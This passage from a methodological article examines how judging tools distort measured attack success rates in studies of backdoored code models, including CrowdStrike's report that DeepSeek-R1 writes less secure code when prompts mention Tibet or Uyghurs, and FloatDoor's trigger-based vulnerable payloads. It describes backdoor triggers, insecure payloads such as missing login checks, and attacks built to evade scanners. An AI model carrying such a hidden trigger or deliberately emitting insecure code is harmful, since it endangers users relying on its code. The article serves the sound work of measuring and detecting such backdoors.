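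The replication's judge, scoring on a five-point scale, also rated 85% of the control answers vulnerable, leaving little room for an increase. The replicators counted every score of 3 or more as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike does not publish its cut-off, tasks or judging instructions. A commenter who read the control answers agreed that they were very insecure, so false alarms may not be the main reason for the high rate. The two studies probably differed in how difficult their tasks were or in what they counted as vulnerable.

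A replication could also fail because it used a different version of the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers to questions on topics sensitive in China, but that a version hosted by Amazon did not. The audit did not test code, but anyone repeating CrowdStrike's experiment should use the published weights.

CrowdStrike reports that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even stronger biases. This would help support the DeepSeek-R1 finding, but the company gives no rates for the smaller model, and any bias in the judge would affect both models' scores.

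### Intent and other explanations

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that a possible explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values might have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which might then have affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

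The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions a simpler possibility, that the training data may contain less high-quality code connected with regions such as Tibet. CrowdStrike could test this with a politically uncontroversial place that is mentioned just as rarely in programming, such as Bhutan. The only uncontroversial place on CrowdStrike's list is the United States, which is mentioned very often.

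CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but it reports only their baseline vulnerability rates and their willingness to write code for Falun Gong, not how the same words affected the security of their code. If their code also became less secure when the instruction mentioned Tibet, DeepSeek's political training would be an unlikely explanation for R1's results.

### Using an analyzer and exploit tests

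A static analyzer would provide a second assessment, largely unaffected by political words in comments or page titles. But it might miss the most serious flaw that CrowdStrike describes. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with sign-up and an administration page, but no check of who was logged in. Analyzers often overlook such omissions.

An exploit test could find this flaw by requesting the administration page without logging in. CrowdStrike says that websites for a football fan club had less severe flaws, but gives no counts. Running the same test on both sets of websites would measure how often the flaw occurs in each.

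For the main experiment, the researchers would need functional and exploit tests for only 50 tasks, because every wording uses the same tasks. At von Arx and colleagues' estimate of three hours per BaxBench task, this would take about 150 hours. The researchers could sort the answers into the four outcomes that Yu and colleagues use, with refusals as a fifth. The invalid PHP program would then count as unbuildable instead of vulnerable.

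Security reviewers could look for unexpected weaknesses by reading a random sample of the programs that pass, with the political words removed to hide which instruction produced each one.

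## How the judging tool changes the reported attack success rate

Studies of backdoored code models use quite different criteria for a successful attack. The table compares these criteria and includes CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1, which concerns a suspected trigger in a model with no known backdoor.

| Study | Oracle | What counts as a success | Invalid code | Rate for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
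| Schuster and colleagues | token match | the planted option ranks first | cannot arise from one token | model before the attack |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | text search | the planted form appears in one of the first *k* suggestions | can still match | unpoisoned model; prompts without the trigger |
| Chen and colleagues | text pattern | the pattern matches | can still match | clean assistant; inputs without the trigger |
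| Tran and colleagues | CodeQL | any form of the target CWE | raises no alert | original model; prompts without the trigger |
| Loose and colleagues | CodeQL | the scenario's weakness | raises no alert; no scoring rule given | first-stage model; auditor's machine |
| Shen and colleagues | language model | the judge calls the code vulnerable | depends on the judge | prompts without the trigger only |
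| Easley and Farquhar | language model with two reference answers | the code resembles the insecure answer | no separate category | score before the defence |
| CrowdStrike | language model | a score past an unpublished cut-off | not reported | instruction without trigger words |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. They wrote about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, but the conditions apply here too. In their medical example, comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another is not evidence about the treatments. Ranking GPT-2's 100% for ECB mode above FloatDoor's 49.0% would be a similar mistake,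 because the first figure counts a single token and the second counts any code in which CodeQL finds the scenario's weakness. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, that some attacks are designed to produce payloads that scanners miss, so the same alarm can count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

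Comparing results with and without the trigger in one study avoids most of these problems, because both use the same definition of success. The oracle's errors still change both rates, and a short formula shows by how much.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let *p* be the true share of vulnerable outputs, *r* the oracle's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. The oracle flags a share *r* of the vulnerable outputs, which adds *r* · *p* to the observed rate. It also flags a share *f* of the secure outputs, which adds *f* · (1 − *p*). The observed rate *q* is therefore

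*q* = *r* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*) · *p*.

As the true attack success rate rises from 0 to 100%, the observed rate rises in a straight line from the tool's false alarm rate to its recall. On the 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari checked, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a false alarm rate of about 0.107. With those error rates, the reported success rate would be 34% for a backdoor that worked every time and about 10.7% for a model that never wrote the weakness.

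The observed rate is correct only when *p* = *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*). For those programs, this point is 14% for CodeQL and 41% for Semgrep. The true share was 39%, which is why Semgrep's total was almost right. The oracle overstates rates below this point and understates rates above it. A typical backdoor experiment has a low baseline rate and a high triggered rate, so these errors can make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

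The formula covers only outputs that the oracle can judge, so researchers should apply it to the valid outputs and report the others separately.

False alarms inflate the attack success rate more when a study counts an attack as successful if any one of several attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*, if the errors are independent. With a false alarm rate of 0.107, a model that wrote only secure code would have an attack@10 of 68%. The actual figure would probably be lower, because an analyzer tends to make the same mistake on similar programs. Aghakhani and colleagues largely avoided the problem by searching only for the planted form.

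### Equal errors shrink the gap

Call the outputs with the trigger and the baseline outputs the two arms of the experiment, as in a medical trial. Suppose the oracle has the same recall and false alarm rate in both. Subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the constant *f* and leaves

*q*₁ − *q*₀ = (*r* − *f*) · (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where 1 marks the triggered arm and 0 the baseline. The factor *r* − *f* is known as Youden's J. It is about 0.23 for CodeQL on the 1,080 programs. For the static analysis in CASE-Bench, where Yu and colleagues used exploits as the reference, it is 0.33. A true gap of 60 percentage points would shrink to 14 points with the first set of error rates and 20 points with the second.

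Apart from chance, equal error rates cannot create a gap where none exists, and they cannot reverse a real one as long as recall exceeds the false alarm rate. But they do shrink the gap, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. If the gap shrinks to 0.33 of its true size, a study needs very roughly nine times as many outputs to detect the same effect as it would with a perfect oracle.

Judging errors affect the ratio of two rates differently from the gap between them. Loose and colleagues describe their model as roughly three times as likely to write exploitable code on the target machine (49.0% versus 15.7%). Misses alone would leave this ratio unchanged, because they reduce both rates by the same proportion. False alarms move it towards 1. Suppose the true rates are 60% with the trigger and 5% without it, a ratio of 12. With CASE-Bench's error rates, the observed rates would be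 46.8% and 28.7%, a ratio of 1.6. If a study publishes both rates, readers can calculate the gap and the ratio.

### Unequal errors can hide or create a gap

The cancellation fails if the oracle is more accurate on one arm than the other. A trigger can easily cause this, since its purpose is to change the code the model writes. The invented cases below show what can happen, with error rates given first for the triggered arm and then for the baseline arm.

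| Case | True rates | Recall | False alarm rate | Observed rates | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 60%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 50%, 20% | 40 | 30 |
| Payload easy to detect | 60%, 20% | 95%, 40% | 5%, 5% | 59%, 12% | 40 | 47 |
| Payload hard to detect | 60%, 20% | 5%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 5%, 20% | 40 | −15 |
| More false alarms with the trigger | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 25%, 5% | 36%, 20% | 0 | 16 |

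An analyzer could exaggerate the backdoor's measured effect if it was also used to select the vulnerable training programs, as CodeQL was in Tran and colleagues' study. The baseline model's mistakes would be more varied, so the analyzer would find a larger share of the vulnerabilities in the triggered arm than in the baseline.

In the third case, the payload could be a missing login check, while the baseline model's usual mistake is SQL injection. An analyzer that detects most injections but hardly any missing checks would flag fewer programs when the trigger is present, so the trigger would appear to make the code safer. The researcher might conclude that the attack had failed, although it had tripled the share of vulnerable programs. This can happen when the study counts every kind of weakness. If it counted only missing login checks, the baseline rate would be lower, but the analyzer would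 still miss most of the vulnerabilities caused by the attack.

In the last case, the trigger raises the reported attack success rate without changing the code's security. If the trigger led the model to use string concatenation to put constant table names into its queries, a syntax rule such as Bandit's B608 would raise more alerts on secure programs. The reported rate would also rise if a language-model judge reacted to trigger words in the code, which is possible in CrowdStrike's study.

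*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports real data in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models, though for exam answers instead of code. The language model Mistral Large judged whether two smaller models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma, with a Youden's J of 0.09, than for Qwen, with 0.38.

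### Correcting the observed rate

If a researcher knows the oracle's error rates, solving the formula for *p* gives an estimate of the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if every program were secure. The denominator rescales the result because the observed rate has a narrower range than the true rate. If recall equals the false alarm rate, the oracle flags vulnerable and secure programs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

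*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and raised one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the original, because false alarms can make up a large share of positive results when few people are infected. The same would be true of a backdoor baseline where few programs are vulnerable.

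The estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Edwards and colleagues give its variance as

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² · *r*(1 − *r*)/*a* + (1 − *p*)² · *f*(1 − *f*)/*b*] / (*r* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of outputs that the oracle scored, *a* the number of truly positive cases in the validation study and *b* the number of truly negative ones. In the HIV example, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Testing more participants in the main study would have helped very little.

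For code, *r* − *f* is small, which increases the uncertainty. Suppose CodeQL flags 20% of 1,000 new programs, and its error rates are the same as on the 1,080 labelled ones. The corrected rate is then 40%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The margin would be larger if the calculation accounted for the similarity among GPT-4o's answers to the same task.

Some researchers use a simpler correction and multiply the observed rate by the oracle's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) does this for jailbreak attacks. One attack, BoN, appeared to be the best because it counted as successful if the judge flagged any of its many samples, but it had the lowest success rate after the correction. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the successful attacks that the oracle missed. In the notation above, precision is *r* · *p* / *q*, so multiplying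 it by *q* gives *r* · *p*. With a recall of 0.34, the result would be about a third of the true rate.

The full correction works well when the error rates are accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.3. With 1,000 outputs and 200 human labels, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected rate contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw rate almost never did. However, the simulation assumed that the judge had the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the outputs under test.

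When error rates differ between models, the correction can make the estimate worse. Fiedler corrected the biology comparison with one set of error rates for both models. This put Gemma 33.0 points behind, further from the truth than the uncorrected 12.7, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. For Gemma, *r* − *f* was too small to support a useful correction.

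### FloatDoor with borrowed error rates

Loose and colleagues do not report CodeQL's recall or false alarm rate on their model's output, so correcting their results would mean using error rates from another study. The table shows three possible pairs of rates. The first comes from the 1,080 programs. The other two are for CodeQL and Joern together in CASE-Bench, one measured on the models' programs and the other on the known vulnerable and repaired versions.

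| Source of the error rates | Recall | False alarm rate | Target machine (observed 49.0%) | Auditor's machine (observed 15.7%) | Baseline (observed 11.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 labelled programs | 0.34 | 0.107 | 164% | 21% | 5% |
| CASE-Bench, models' programs | 0.60 | 0.27 | 67% | −34% | −46% |
| CASE-Bench, known versions | 0.83 | 0.13 | 51% | 4% | −2% |

For the top left result, the calculation is (0.490 − 0.107) / (0.340 − 0.107) = 0.383 / 0.233 = 1.64. Rates of 164% and −46% are both impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that such values occur when no true rate could produce the observed rate given the chosen error rates. An oracle with a recall of 34% should flag at most about 34% of the outputs, even if all of them are vulnerable, but CodeQL flagged 49.0%. An oracle with a false alarm rate of 27% should flag at least about 27%, but CodeQL flagged only 11.8% of the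 baseline.

Chance could explain part of the mismatch, since the test probably had only 17 scenarios. If all 17 programs were vulnerable, an analyzer with a recall of 34% would flag eight or more of them about 19% of the time. If all 17 were secure, an analyzer with a false alarm rate of 27% would flag two or fewer about 12% of the time. So the impossible values do not prove that the borrowed rates are wrong for FloatDoor.

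They are also doubtful because CodeQL's recall is probably higher on the FloatDoor scenarios, most of which Pearce and colleagues adapted from CodeQL's own examples, and because some of the alerts that CASE-Bench counted as false alarms may have been correct.

The last row contains almost no impossible values, but this does not show that its error rates are right, because many other pairs of error rates would also give results between 0 and 100%. If we ignore chance variation and assume the error rates are equal in both arms, FloatDoor's published figures are possible only if recall is at least 49.0% and the false alarm rate is at most 11.8%. Within those limits, the true rate on the target machine could be anywhere from 42% to 100%, and the true baseline anywhere from 0 to 24%. The true gap would be at least the observed 37.2 points, since equal error rates cannot make the observed gap larger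 than the true one.

However, it is doubtful that CodeQL has the same error rates on code from both machines. On the target machine, the model may copy plain forms of the mistakes in its training data, which CodeQL can detect easily. The vulnerabilities that remain on the auditor's machine may be less obvious. CodeQL would then miss a larger share of them, and the observed gap could be larger than the true one. Error rates from another study cannot settle this, because they were measured on other programs. Only labels for FloatDoor's output on both machines, and for the baseline model's output, would show whether CodeQL was equally accurate on all of them.

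### A validation sample from both arms

A researcher can collect such labels without reading every program. In an invented example, a backdoored model writes 1,000 valid programs with the trigger and 1,000 without it, and an analyzer flags 490 of the first group and 118 of the second. The researcher randomly draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged programs from each group, 400 in total, and has people check them for the target weakness. The last row of the example shows what they find.

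| | Trigger, flagged | Trigger, not flagged | No trigger, flagged | No trigger, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 490 | 510 | 118 | 882 |
| Labelled sample | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truly vulnerable in the sample | 90 | 30 | 60 | 10 |

With these samples, the researcher can estimate each true rate without dividing by *r* − *f*. In the triggered arm, 90% of the flagged programs and 30% of the unflagged ones are vulnerable, so the estimate is 0.49 × 0.90 + 0.51 × 0.30 = 59.4%. The same calculation gives 15.9% without the trigger. These estimates always fall between 0 and 100% because each is a weighted average of two shares.

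The margins of error are about 6 and 5 percentage points. The gap is 43.5 points, with a margin of about 8, compared with 37.2 points from the analyzer. Scoring more programs with the analyzer would barely reduce these margins, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels.

Measured against the labels, the analyzer's recall is about 74% with the trigger but only 45% without it, and its false alarm rate is 12% with the trigger and 6% without it. If the researcher had labelled only triggered outputs and used their error rates to correct both arms, the estimated baseline would have been roughly zero and the estimated gap about 60 points, which is 16 points too large. Labelling only flagged programs would leave out more than half of the vulnerable baseline programs.

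Dividing the labels unevenly can therefore make sense. Checking 40 flagged and 160 unflagged baseline programs, instead of 100 of each, would reduce the baseline's margin of error from 5.4 to 4.6 points. The researcher could use a small pilot sample to choose the split.

A random sample of 200 programs per arm, labelled by people without any analyzer, would give a margin of error of about 8.5 points for the gap, so the analyzer adds little precision in this example. Similarly, when Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared seven language-model judges with human ratings of chatbot answers, none was accurate enough to improve on an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. An analyzer is still useful for scanning many prompts or models with little effort, but a study with a fixed set of outputs may need it less than expected.

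Labelers should not know which arm a program came from or whether the analyzer flagged it. Otherwise they might look harder for flaws in triggered or flagged code and introduce a new difference between the arms. Their instructions should name the target weakness, and two people should label at least part of the sample independently.

The margins above are too narrow if the model answered each prompt several times, because they were calculated as if every program were independent. The sample should cover many prompts, and the researcher can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw prompts rather than individual programs, and keep all of a prompt's outputs together, both with and without the trigger.

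Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, along with the difference in Youden's J. A backdoor study would need the same figures for each arm. If the difference between arms is not statistically significant, that does not justify using one correction for both arms. On a set of mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well Mistral Large judged two models. Yet a shared correction put one of them, Gemma, 8.9 points behind the other, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

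In a study as small as FloatDoor's, reviewers could read every program instead of a sample. With 17 scenarios, three runs and at most three conditions, there would be no more than 153 programs.
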